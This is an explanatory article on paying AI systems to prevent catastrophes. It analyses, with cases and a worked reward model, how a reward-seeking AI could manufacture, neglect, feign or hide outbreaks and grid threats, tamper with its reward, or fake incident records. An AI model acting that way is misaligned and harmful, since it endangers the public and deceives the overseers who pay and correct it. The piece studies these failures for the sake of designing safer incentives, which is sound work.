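# Paying an AI to prevent catastrophes, and the risk that it causes or hides them

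## What it means to reward an AI for preventing catastrophes

A catastrophe-avoidance reward is a reward or payment to an AI system that depends on catastrophes not happening, or on the system's having prevented them. It has two basic forms. A *rescue bonus* pays the AI each time the record shows that it stopped a threat. A threat is a condition that will probably become a catastrophe unless someone acts. *No-incident pay* rewards the AI for each period in which the record shows no threat and no catastrophe. An AI could earn a rescue bonus by creating a threat itself, and could earn no-incident pay by hiding one. People have long had this worry about paid rescuers, and a newspaper story about a dog had made it familiar to readers by the 1880s.

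### The dog and the beefsteak

The fullest account is The New York Times' *Dog a Fake Hero*, a dispatch from Paris published on 2 February 1908. The Paris police were testing dogs for lonely beats in the outskirts, and one candidate was a Newfoundland whose owner lived beside the Seine. The dog pulled out a child who had fallen into the river, and got a beefsteak. It made another rescue two days later, and more followed. The neighbours suspected that a criminal was throwing children into the water, so they kept watch and caught the dog pushing them in. The correspondent wrote that the dog had found "a profitable source of revenue".

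It probably never happened. The correspondent offered it only as "a good story" that was "going the rounds", and the details shift from one telling to the next. In the version that a New Zealand newspaper, the *Colonist*, printed that May under *News Items*, the dog was already on the police's probationary staff, saved at least one child a day and left the force in disgrace. Twenty-three years before the Paris dispatch, Clara French, in *A Ruse Dog*, a letter to the London weekly *The Spectator*, had set the same tale on a pier in Lake Ontario, with cakes and sweets in place of steak. (When the Taranaki Herald's *Another Dog Story* reprinted her letter a few months later, someone at the paper added the dry remark that the story leaves out what the dog got the second time.)

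The story clearly shows each part of the problem, though it isn't evidence about dogs, let alone AI. People reward rescues, the rescuer can cause the danger it rescues people from, and those giving the rewards see the rescue but not how the child got into the water.

### Agents, rewards and overseers

Describing an AI in the dog's position requires a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI research that studies how systems learn from rewards.

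An *agent* is a system that takes in observations and acts on them. For an AI that guards a power grid, the observations are readings from substations and traffic on the control network, and the *actions* might be raising an alarm, disconnecting a line, rerouting power, or doing nothing for the next minute. A *policy* is the rule that determines the agent's next action from everything it has observed so far. In a modern system, this rule is a huge learned function. The *reward* is a number sent to the agent, or to the procedure that trains it, as the agent runs, and a higher number is supposed to mean that things are going better.

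*Reinforcement learning* uses those numbers to find a good policy. The algorithm "must learn how to maximize its expected reward", according to *Reward Hacking*, a set of university lecture slides by Hasegawa-Johnson. The agent tries actions without being shown the right answer, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Researchers writing in The Conversation trace the problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how a doctor with two untested treatments and a line of patients should assign the treatments to cure the most people. Choosing a treatment is the action and a cured patient is the reward. The problem is hard because the doctor doesn't know at first how the actions affect the reward, and can learn this only by treating people.

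Rewards arrive at different times, so the agent also needs an exchange rate between now and later. The usual device is *discounting*. Pick a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and let the agent maximise the expected value of

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. If a step is a week and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 100 that comes a year from now counts for about 59 today. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it counts for less than half a point. Penalties shrink in the same way. An agent that discounts steeply has little reason to care about an investigation that will end in two years' time, and little reason to do slow preventive work that pays off then either. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 can afford to wait for both.

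The *overseer* is the person or institution that judges the AI's work and sets its reward, often with a program doing the routine scoring. Taylor (2016) included in a list of open research topics how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its performance accurately. This question matters because the AI's own actions partly determine what the overseer sees.

*Learning with catastrophes*, a post on training methods, separates the reward from the judgment about catastrophe. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 for each episode of work, while a separate judge, such as a quality analyst, reads the transcript and decides whether anything in it looks catastrophic. With a catastrophe-avoidance reward, the judgment about danger determines the reward. When the overseer concludes that the AI stopped a catastrophe, there is no catastrophe to examine. The overseer of the grid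 therefore bases the reward on outage logs, alarm histories and quite possibly the AI's own incident reports.

The article in The Conversation uses a thought experiment to show why this gap matters. A magic box displays a number for how good the world is, a camera reads the number, and the agent receives the camera's reading as its reward. As long as nothing blocks the camera's view, every past reward fits the theory that reward follows the box equally as well as the theory that it follows the camera. If someone puts a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens, the two theories predict different rewards, and the agent receives the number on the paper. For the grid, the box would be the actual danger of a blackout and the camera would be the incident record.

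### Three things called reward

People use "reward" for at least three arrangements, and an argument that holds for one can fail for another.

In the first, the reward is a training signal. A developer runs the system through many episodes, scores each one, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When training ends, the scoring ends too, but the system keeps the tendencies it learned. It may or may not pursue reward for its own sake. A system rewarded in training for preventing catastrophes might learn to look hard for threats, to create them, or to pursue high scores in general.

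A performance measure in deployment works differently. Suppose the utility company counts incidents each quarter and uses the count to decide whether to keep the grid AI, extend it to more substations or replace it with a competitor's. The company may never use the count to change the AI's internals. The count still has effects, because the company keeps the systems that score well, and because an AI that can read its instructions may know about the count and the decisions that depend on it.

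The third is payment in roughly the ordinary sense, for AIs that have their own goals. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that emerged from training with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips. Such an AI currently has little to lose by rebelling, since humans would modify it or shut it down if it simply began making paperclips. The paper proposes committing to pay the AI for its service and letting it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting, so that it has something to lose if a rebellion fails. Payment for preventing catastrophes would be a special case of this payment for service, and would give an incentive to an AI that values money for what it buys.

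The Newfoundland's steak was both a training signal, because it shaped the dog's habits, and a payment, because the dog wanted it. This partly explains why the story is easy to follow, but it is also a reason to be careful with it, since an AI can receive either one without the other. A developer could train a system on rescue bonuses and then deploy it with no bonus. Another system might never have met such a reward in training and first read about one in a contract.

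### Jobs that might carry such a reward

An AI could warn of pandemics by reading hospital admissions, laboratory reports and sewage samples from many cities and flagging clusters that look like the start of an outbreak. A health agency could pay a rescue bonus for each outbreak the AI catches while it is still small, or a flat amount of no-incident pay for each month in which no outbreak passes a certain size. A power grid operator could likewise pay an AI for each intrusion it blocks, or for each quarter without a serious one.

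The job with the highest stakes is guarding against other AI systems. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a mathematical post on agents that can hand decisions over to a human advisor, deals with catastrophes that the human operator cannot mitigate alone, such as the arrival of an unfriendly AI. Each delay risks a permanent loss, so the agent must be more capable than its advisor. A government that wanted an AI to watch for such systems and stop them would be hiring it to do something the government's own experts could not do, and would have to decide how much to pay.

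In all these jobs the bad event is rare and enormous, which inclines the overseer towards either a rescue bonus or no-incident pay. A rescue bonus pays the AI nothing for a decade without incidents, even if the AI's careful work prevented them. No-incident pay rewards that work, but it pays a lazy AI just as much if no incident happens by luck.

### The argument

AI textbooks have made a version of this argument about cleaning agents for thirty years. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) explained how to choose a performance measure, using the example of an agent that cleans a floor. If the designer scores it by the amount of dirt it cleans up, they wrote, some clever agent is bound to "bring in a load of dirt each morning", clean it up quickly and get a good score. The designer really wants to measure how clean the floor is, which they conceded is harder than weighing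 the dirt. *Social Impact*, a section of another AI textbook, makes the same point with a cleaning robot that creates messes in order to clean them.

A robot rewarded for the state of the floor can exploit the reward in a different way. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary office robot that earns its reward when the office is free of messes. The robot might cover the messes with something it can't see through, disable its own vision so that it finds none, or hide whenever people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess. This is an example of *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly on the stated reward in a way the designers did not intend.

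Both risks appear in these examples if the dirt is replaced with a pandemic. The 1995 agent becomes an AI that starts outbreaks in order to contain them, and the 2016 robot becomes one that suppresses the case reports. It isn't clear who first made this substitution, and the result is probably best treated as the old suspicion of paid rescuers applied to AI. The closest thing to an experiment is a text-only scenario in *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, where an AI piloting a drone earns reward for each fire it detects and can also light fires.

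Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. The AI's reward rises when the record shows that it prevented a catastrophe, or when the record shows no catastrophe.
2. The AI chooses its actions for their effect on that reward.
3. The AI is able to cause, feign or conceal threats.
4. Doing so pays better than honest work, and better than the other ways of getting the reward.
5. The overseer would not find out in time to spoil the gain.

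If all five hold, the AI will cause, feign or conceal threats. (Letting an existing threat grow until a rescue is worth more belongs here too, though it takes no special ability beyond waiting.)

Premise 1 is about the record because, as the box and the camera show, the overseer can pay only for what it has on file. Premise 2 is about what drives the AI's choices, which is a stronger claim than saying that a reward once shaped the AI in training. An AI that prevents outbreaks because it cares about the people who would fall ill does not satisfy Premise 2, whatever its contract offers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls an AI that does satisfy it a "reward-seeker".

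Premise 4 requires the scheme to be a better way to earn reward than both honest work and every other shortcut. How it compares with honest work depends on how often real threats arise and how hard they are to stop. But an AI that could start an epidemic and then stop it might find it far easier to alter the figure in the payment system. This would be *reward tampering*, which means changing the mechanism that computes or delivers the reward, or the data that the mechanism reads.

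In premise 5, what counts as "in time" depends on how the AI discounts future rewards and on whether the overseer can take back rewards it has already given. The neighbours on the Seine eventually caught the Newfoundland, for example, but they couldn't take back the steaks it had already eaten.

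## Causing, neglecting, feigning and hiding a catastrophe

An AI that watches for outbreaks on behalf of a health agency has four ways to raise its pay without making anyone safer. One is to create a *manufactured threat*, a real threat that the AI causes in order to earn a reward for removing it. For example, the AI might give a laboratory bad handling instructions, wait for the first infections, and then direct the agency to the laboratory. Another is to exploit a *neglected threat*, which the AI did not start but lets grow because a late rescue earns more than early prevention. For example, it might notice six strange cases of pneumonia in March but wait to raise the alarm until April, when there are four hundred.

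The other two ways involve manipulating the record on which the AI's reward depends. A *feigned threat* is one the AI makes up, such as an outbreak that it reports and then, a few weeks later, claims to have stopped. A *concealed catastrophe* is a real threat or harm that the AI keeps out of the record, for instance by filing the pneumonia cases as winter flu.

| Behaviour | What happens in the world | What the overseer's record shows | Who is harmed |
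| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufactured threat | The AI starts an outbreak and then stops it | An outbreak and a rescue, with nothing about the AI's part in the cause | People who fall ill before the rescue, and many more if it fails; the overseer, who pays for it |
| Neglected threat | An outbreak starts without the AI, which waits and then stops it | An outbreak and a rescue, with too late a date of detection | People who fall ill during the wait; the overseer, who pays more than early action would have cost |
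| Feigned threat | Nothing, apart from the response to the alarm | An outbreak and a rescue | The overseer; people in needless quarantine; patients whose doctors are busy with the alarm |
| Concealed catastrophe | An outbreak spreads | No outbreak | The sick and everyone they infect, since nobody sends help; the overseer, who pays for safety it didn't get |

Every entry in the record of a threat that the AI caused can be true, because there was an outbreak and the AI did stop it. An AI that causes or neglects a threat also has a reason to stop it successfully, because it earns no bonus if it fails. An AI that hides an outbreak has no such reason unless the outbreak is about to become too big to hide.

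Neglect usually involves some concealment, since the AI has to keep the six cases in March to itself. It still counts as neglect because the AI plans to report them later and collect the payment. If the outbreak then gets out of control and the AI decides never to report it, the AI has gone from neglecting a threat to hiding a catastrophe.

Maritime law has a similar list, because people who save ships have long worked for a rescue bonus. According to IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*, a 1910 convention set the rule of "no cure, no pay", and a new convention replaced it in 1989. The *Text of Convention* still gives a reward for salvage that has a useful result and, with some exceptions, nothing otherwise. But under Article 18, *The effect of salvor's misconduct*, salvors can lose some or all of their pay if their own fault or neglect made the rescue necessary or more difficult,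 or if they were dishonest. These cases resemble manufactured, neglected and feigned threats. The article doesn't cover concealed catastrophes, presumably because salvors are rewarded for rescues and not for periods without accidents.

Article 18 is broader than the definitions here in one respect, because a salvor can lose the money through carelessness as well as scheming. A threat counts as manufactured only if the AI causes it in order to get the reward, so a threat that it causes by carelessness does not count.

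### When the reward is the reason

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test for reasons of this kind. An agent intends an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so the loss of the car was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

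For the outbreak AI, the test is whether it would have given the laboratory the correct instructions if it were going to get the rescue bonus with or without an outbreak. If so, the outbreak was a manufactured threat. For a suspected case of neglect, the test is whether the AI would still wait if an alarm in March earned as much as a rescue in April.

Running the test on a real system is harder. Ward and colleagues describe an exchange in which GPT-4, a language model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence may have made the request look more suspicious, but a naive reading of the test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Similarly, an AI told that its bonus is guaranteed might behave well because the promise looks like part of an evaluation.

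Accidental side effects don't meet the test for manufactured threats. Suppose the grid AI reroutes power around a failing substation and overloads an old line by doing so. It then saves the line too and earns a second bonus. The AI caused a real threat and profited from it, but it would have rerouted the power even without the second bonus. According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the law treats a side effect as intended if it was extremely likely, an idea known as *oblique intent*. A court that applied this idea to the AI might hold that it intended the overload. The overload still wouldn't be a manufactured threat, because the AI didn't cause it for the sake of the bonus.

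An honest false alarm can leave the same record as a feigned threat. For example, an AI might report an outbreak because a batch of test kits was contaminated. The agency closes some schools and the reported cases stop, though there were never any real ones. Whether the AI feigned the threat depends on what it had grounds to believe when it made the report, and on what it does next. If it learns about the test kits and withdraws the alarm, it has made a mistake, but if it logs a rescue anyway, it has feigned a threat.

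### Tampering and protection rackets

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares reward tampering to a bear that does tricks for fish and realises it can simply take them. By tampering with the payment system, the outbreak AI could collect its payment without an outbreak, a rescue, or even a report of one.

The boundary is less clear for false reports. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates tampering with the reward function, the program that turns information into a reward, from tampering with its input. In one of the paper's examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show it at the destination, and stops driving. Forged laboratory results also give the reward function false information, so many feigned threats and concealed catastrophes are also cases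 of input tampering.

An AI can manufacture a threat, such as an outbreak, without any tampering. The information about the outbreak and the rescue is accurate, but the AI has created a situation for which the reward function pays too much. Everitt and colleagues call this "gaming" a reward function and don't count it as tampering. An overseer could therefore protect the payment system and every sensor perfectly and still pay for manufactured outbreaks.

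Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, find the line between tampering and gaming "somewhat imprecise", because a reward function could in principle take the condition of the sensors into account and forbid tampering too. Their own definition covers both. It compares the reward that the AI receives (the proxy) with the reward that would express what people want (the true reward). Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

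$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Let $\pi$ be a policy of quietly preventing outbreaks, so that none occur and the AI earns no bonuses. Let $\pi'$ be a policy of starting two outbreaks and stopping both, which makes thirty people ill and earns two bonuses. $\pi'$ scores higher than $\pi$ on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward. The same comparison works for neglecting, feigning and hiding a catastrophe, so all four behaviours can be reward hacking in this sense, whether or not they involve tampering.

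A protection racket looks more like a manufactured threat than tampering does. Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, describes the local strong man who makes merchants pay to avoid damage that he himself threatens to do. The merchants have to know where the danger comes from, or they would have no reason to pay him. A manufactured threat works the other way round, because an overseer who knew where the outbreak came from would not pay the bonus. (An AI whose scheme came to light could switch to extortion and demand money not to do it again. At that point it would no longer need a rescue bonus at all.)

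Tilly also used the word more widely. He wrote that a government "has organized a protection racket" to the extent that it protects its citizens from threats that are imaginary or that its own activities have caused. In this sense, both feigned and manufactured threats are rackets, though the citizens may not know it. Tilly distinguishes a racketeer from a legitimate protector mainly by whether the danger is real and whether it comes from outside. The definitions here apply both criteria, among others, to an AI.

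### Committing catastrophes and stopping them

Much of the research on AI and catastrophe addresses problems other than paying an AI to prevent one. Paul Christiano's post on training methods where a judge reads transcripts, for example, is about catastrophes that the agent itself commits, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. He says a transcript should count as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that people could fairly expect it to handle. By that standard, an outbreak that the AI had no part in and no way to prevent would not count.

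In one version of Christiano's scheme, an adversary looks for situations that would make the agent fail, and each failure it finds is added to the agent's training data as an example with a reward of −1. The agent gets no credit for rescues. An AI benefits from threats only if it is rewarded for stopping them, so this agent has no use for extra danger, which would only give it more chances to fail. It could still gain by hiding its failures, and Christiano noted that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge.

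A manufactured outbreak is a catastrophe in both senses. A judge who read the whole transcript, including the instructions to the laboratory, would fail the AI for it, but an overseer who saw only the incident log would pay a bonus.

### Hard cases

The AI might release a mild disease in one town because it sincerely believes that this will prevent a much deadlier outbreak next winter. In *Vaccination against ASI*, a forum user proposed that humans cause a catastrophe for a similar reason. The user expects artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than people, to kill everyone, and suggests first releasing a weaker AI with orders to kill. According to the plan, humanity would defeat the weaker AI after destruction comparable to the Second World War and would be much more careful afterwards. One commenter called this the most "super-villain plan" they had seen on the site,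 though they thought a simulated version might have some merit.

Nobody in that plan is after a rescue bonus, and neither is the AI that releases the mild disease. It would release the disease even if it already had the bonus, but not if it learned that no deadlier outbreak was coming. The AI caused a real threat, but it did not manufacture one in the sense used here, because it didn't act for the bonus. Motives can also be mixed. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. They count all three as intended. By the same reasoning, an AI has manufactured a threat if it released the disease partly for the bonus and would not have released it without the bonus.

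With a risky drill, most depends on the record. The grid AI cuts the power to a district one Sunday night to see whether the hospital's generators start. If it logs this as a drill, it has feigned nothing. Should a generator fail, the danger is real but accidental. If the drill goes smoothly and the AI logs an attack that it repelled, it has feigned a threat. (An AI that picked the hospital because it knew the generator would fail, and wanted the bonus for the rescue, has manufactured one, whatever it writes in the log.)

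Suppose the grid AI has been resetting some faulty relays every night, although nobody asked it to. It stops, the relays fail, and it earns a bonus for preventing a blackout. Whether it caused the threat depends on the *baseline*, the hypothetical course of events with which its contribution is compared. If the baseline is a grid without the AI, the relays would have failed anyway and the AI merely neglected them. If the baseline is the grid as it ran last month, the AI caused the failure. Amodei and colleagues met the same difficulty in measuring a robot's impact. Comparing the robot with one that does nothing can mislead, because a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box will drop it. The relay case can reasonably be settled by asking whether anyone had come to depend on the AI's work. If the company had moved its repair crew elsewhere because the relays seemed fine,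 stopping without warning is much like dropping the box. In either case, the AI manufactured or neglected the threat only if it stopped for the sake of the later bonus, and not if it needed the time for its assigned work.

An exaggerated report is part real and part feigned. If there are forty cases and the AI reports four thousand, it may have stopped a real outbreak, but the other 3,960 cases are feigned. An exaggerated probability is harder to divide this way, because a threat is by definition something that will *probably* become a catastrophe. If the AI puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and reports 60%, it has feigned a threat, even though the forty patients exist.

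The last case is an AI that has no plan to create threats but whose training favoured creating them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a governor who pays a bounty on snakes, which leads people to breed snakes in order to kill them and collect it. It also describes an AI in a boat-racing game that circles the same three targets for points and never finishes the course. The breeders planned to collect the bounty, and would presumably have stopped breeding snakes if the governor had paid them regardless. The boat-racing AI didn't need a plan to learn to circle, because training gave it more points for circling than for racing.

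Ward and colleagues discuss an experiment showing that such a habit can continue when it isn't needed to get the reward that produced it. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far right end. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still headed for the end of the level. By the test of intention, it wasn't trying to get the coin, although rewards for getting the coin had taught it to run right. An outbreak AI trained on rescue bonuses could likewise keep giving laboratories bad instructions after the bonus was guaranteed or removed.

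Its outbreaks should still count as manufactured threats, because the AI learned to cause them by being rewarded for removing them, even if it doesn't plan to earn the reward. Premise 2 of the argument says that the AI chooses its actions for their effect on the reward. This AI doesn't, so an AI could create threats even if premise 2 were false. Cancelling the bonus when the AI goes into service would remove a planning AI's reason for starting outbreaks, but it wouldn't by itself remove a habit learned in training.

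## A worked model of when danger becomes profitable

Premise 4 of the argument is that creating, feigning or hiding threats earns the AI more reward than honest work. Whether this is true depends on quantities such as how often threats arise by themselves and how often a rescue fails. A model with three states is enough to show how these quantities interact. The model is only an illustration, with round, invented numbers that describe no real system. It also assumes the other premises, which are that the AI can start a threat, that it cares only about its reward, and that the overseer never finds out.

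### Waiting and provoking

The world is always in one of three states. In *Quiet*, nothing is wrong. In *Threat*, an outbreak has begun. In *Disaster*, a rescue has failed and the outbreak has become a catastrophe. The model stops there, so there are no more threats or bonuses. Time moves in steps, which can be thought of as weeks.

In Quiet, the AI can wait or provoke a threat. If it waits, a threat has a 1% chance of arising naturally that week. If it provokes one, the threat is certain. In Threat, the AI attempts a rescue, which takes a week and succeeds 99% of the time. Success earns the AI a rescue bonus of 1 and brings back Quiet, while failure leads to Disaster. The discount factor is 0.99.

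Let $V_Q$ and $V_T$ be the expected discounted sum of all future bonuses for an AI that is now in Quiet or in Threat. In Disaster this sum is 0. A rescue succeeds with probability 0.99, pays 1, and puts the AI back in Quiet a week later, so

$$V_T = 0.99\,(1 + 0.99\,V_Q) = 0.99 + 0.9801\,V_Q.$$

(The first 0.99 is the chance of success and the second is the discount.) This equation holds whatever the AI does in Quiet. Suppose that it always waits there. A week later it is in Threat with probability 0.01 and still in Quiet with probability 0.99, which gives

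$$V_Q = 0.99\,(0.01\,V_T + 0.99\,V_Q) = 0.0099\,V_T + 0.9801\,V_Q.$$

Collecting the $V_Q$ terms gives $0.0199\,V_Q = 0.0099\,V_T$, or $V_Q \approx 0.4975\,V_T$. Substituting the expression for $V_T$ gives $V_Q \approx 0.4925 + 0.4876\,V_Q$, so $V_Q \approx 0.96$. For an AI that waits for threats, the expected present value of future bonuses is therefore slightly less than one bonus.

Now suppose that the AI provokes a threat whenever the world is quiet. It is then certain to be in Threat a week later, so

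$$V_Q = 0.99\,V_T = 0.9801 + 0.9703\,V_Q, \qquad V_Q \approx \frac{0.9801}{0.0297} \approx 33.$$

Provoking is worth about 34 times as much to the AI as waiting, but everyone else bears the added risk of Disaster. An AI that waits spends on average 100 weeks in Quiet and one in Threat for each rescue it attempts. One attempt in a hundred fails, so the expected time to Disaster is 100 × 101 = 10,100 weeks, or about 194 years. Provoking shortens each cycle to two weeks, which reduces the expected time to Disaster to 200 weeks, or less than four years.

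Provoking doesn't earn the AI more bonuses in total, though. Under either policy it can expect 99 successful rescues before the one that fails. Those rescues take four years if it provokes and two centuries if it waits, so an AI that didn't discount and had unlimited time would be indifferent between the two. Even slight impatience makes provoking the better policy. With a discount factor of 0.9999 a week, which is a discount rate of about half a percent a year, waiting is worth 49 and provoking 97. A deadline has the same effect even without discounting. If the health agency will replace the AI after 1,000 weeks, provoking earns it about 98 bonuses on average and waiting earns fewer than ten.

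The model assumes the AI loses nothing by provoking a threat, which favors the scheme. If provoking took effort or meant giving up other rewards, the loss would have to reach about 0.95 per provocation, nearly the whole bonus, before waiting became the better choice. A failed rescue permanently ends the AI's income, but the prospect of losing that income also does little to protect the public, because it comes only from further threats.

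### A penalty for disaster

The obvious repair is to charge the AI a penalty $K$ whenever Disaster happens. The charge doesn't depend on who started the outbreak, so the overseer doesn't need to catch the AI provoking anything. Write $s$ for the chance that a rescue succeeds. One rescue attempt now has an expected payoff of

$$g = s - (1-s)K,$$

and the value of being in Threat becomes $V_T = g + 0.99\,s\,V_Q$. Solving the equations again with $s = 0.99$ gives about $0.97\,g$ for waiting and $33.3\,g$ for provoking. Both are $g$ multiplied by a positive number, and the number for provoking is much larger. If $g$ is positive, the AI wants as many threats as it can get. If $g$ is negative, it wants as few as possible. The switch comes at $g = 0$, so each threat is worth having as long as

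$$K < \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

For $s = 0.99$ the limit is 99, and for $s = 0.999$ it is 999. The ratio $s/(1-s)$ is also the number of rescues the AI can expect before a failure, so the penalty has to outweigh all the bonuses the AI would collect before Disaster combined. The discount factor and the natural rate of threats affect how much the AI gains or loses by provoking threats, but they don't affect the limit.

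This means that a given penalty deters a skilled rescuer less than a clumsy one:

| Chance that a rescue succeeds | Penalty for Disaster | Value of waiting | Value of provoking | Expected weeks to Disaster if the AI takes the better-paid option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 0 | 0.96 | 33.0 | 200 |
| 99% | 50 | 0.48 | 16.3 | 200 |
| 99% | 150 | −0.50 | −17.0 | 10,100 |
| 99.9% | 150 | 0.83 | 40.3 | 2,000 |

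The last two rows show what could happen when a developer improves the system. With a penalty of 150, an AI that succeeds 99% of the time does best by waiting. If an upgrade then cuts its failure rate by a factor of ten and the overseer leaves the penalty unchanged, provoking becomes profitable, and disaster comes about five times sooner than before the upgrade.

An overseer might set $K$ at a million, on the grounds that a pandemic is far worse than 999 missed bonuses. In the model this works unless the AI fails less than about once in a million attempts. When the reward is a training signal, a developer can set the penalty as high as they like, but a very rare penalty may hardly ever come up in training. When the reward is a payment to an AI with its own goals, the overseer can't take away more than the AI has. Whenever $K$ is above the limit, the honest job also has a negative value, as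 the third row shows. The AI loses on average from every natural threat it deals with, so an AI that could turn the job down would do so unless the overseer paid it something besides the bonus. A high penalty for Disaster also gives the AI a reason to conceal one.

### Letting threats grow, or making them up

The AI that waits seems honest only because the model gives it no way to prevent a threat. Suppose it sees the six strange cases of pneumonia early enough to end the outbreak with one telephone call. If it calls, no threat enters the record, the world stays in Quiet, and the AI earns nothing. If it keeps silent, the world soon moves to Threat, which is worth about 1.93 to an AI that waits. When $K$ is below $s/(1-s)$, the AI gains from a threat whatever its cause, so neglect is profitable under the same condition as provoking.

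*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In one, the reward is wrong and the designer has to change what earns it. In the other, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a gap that the designer has to close. An overseer who sees manufactured outbreaks as a gap might cut the AI off from laboratories. In the model, this removes the option to provoke, and the expected time to Disaster goes back up to 10,100 weeks. But the AI still gains by not making the telephone call, because the reward hasn't changed.

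A feigned threat is better business than a real one, at least if nobody checks. Suppose the AI reports an imaginary outbreak one week and announces its end the next, and ignore the occasional real threat in between. It earns 1 every two weeks and no rescue can fail, so

$$V_Q = 0.99\,(1 + 0.99\,V_Q), \qquad V_Q = \frac{0.99}{0.0199} \approx 50.$$

That compares with 33 for provoking real threats. A penalty for Disaster can't deter this AI, because an imaginary outbreak can't become a Disaster. The comparison would change quickly if the agency sent someone to count the patients, because they would find patients in an outbreak the AI had provoked but none in an imaginary one.

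### Hiding a threat under no-incident pay

No-incident pay reverses the AI's interest in new threats. If the AI gets this pay weekly, a new threat brings it no bonus and puts a week's pay at risk. It therefore has no reason to start one, and it will gladly make the telephone call if that takes little effort. The problem arises when a threat already exists and takes a lot of effort to remove.

Say that a real repair costs the AI 5, in whatever units its reward uses. Keeping the threat out of the record costs 1, but there is then a 2% chance that the threat will grow into a disaster too large to hide, which costs the AI a penalty $L$. If the repair leaves the week's record clean, both choices earn the same no-incident pay, and hiding is cheaper when

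$$1 + 0.02\,L < 5, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad L < 200.$$

In general, concealment is more profitable for the AI when $L$ is less than the cost it saves divided by the chance of disaster. With $L$ at 150, each hidden threat costs the AI 1 + 3 = 4 units on average instead of 5. Over fifty hidden threats, the AI saves 50 units and causes about one disaster by staying silent.

The figure of 200 is a low estimate. The repair might put the threat on record, for example because the agency has to send a team. The AI would then also lose that week's pay, and if the pay were 3, the limit would rise to (5 + 3 − 1)/0.02 = 350. At a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty that arrives 69 weeks later counts for half as much, which raises the original limit from 200 to 400. Halving the chance that a hidden threat becomes a disaster has the same effect. An AI that can judge which threats will probably fade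 by themselves would hide those and repair the rest, so the penalty would have to be larger to make it repair them all.

A rescue bonus therefore gives an AI a reason to manufacture, neglect or feign threats, while no-incident pay gives it a reason to conceal catastrophes. An AI that earns rescue bonuses also has a reason to hide its failures if it faces a penalty for Disaster.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

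The calculations assume an AI that works out which policy earns the most reward. The boat-racing AI found its rewarding loop without such planning, and so did a bicycle-riding agent in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) set out to teach an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal.

Randløv (1998) described the balancing half of the problem for Danish readers in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"). At each step, the agent received the simulated bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the position and motion of the handlebars. It could twist the handlebars or shift its weight. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over, which happened about 500 times before the agent could keep it upright for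 1,000 seconds.

Riding to a goal is harder to learn this way, because an agent that wobbles about at random may never reach the goal and receive the reward. Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and didn't punish it for riding away. The agent "drove in circles with a radius of 20–50 meters" around its starting point, according to their paper as quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It earned reward as it approached the goal on one side of each circle, and riding away on the other side brought no penalty and let it approach again.

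Klassen's lecture slides include a smaller version with numbers. A bicycle moves along a line of positions that leads to a goal worth 100 points, and it loses 1 point with every move. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this forever and collect more than the goal is worth.

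A rescue bonus has the same structure, since it pays for the move from Threat to Quiet and deducts nothing for the move from Quiet to Threat. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) identified the general condition that such progress rewards violate. A reward that meets this condition deducts whatever it added for entering a state when the agent leaves that state.

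The bicycle example is good evidence that ordinary training can find a loop of this kind, and that competent designers can fail to foresee it. It is much weaker evidence about outbreaks. The bicycle agent received reward within moments of turning towards the goal, and it rode away by accident from the start. An AI would have to take many specific steps to start an outbreak before it received any bonus, and trial and error is unlikely to find that sequence unless training includes easier versions of it.

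### Treating a means as an end

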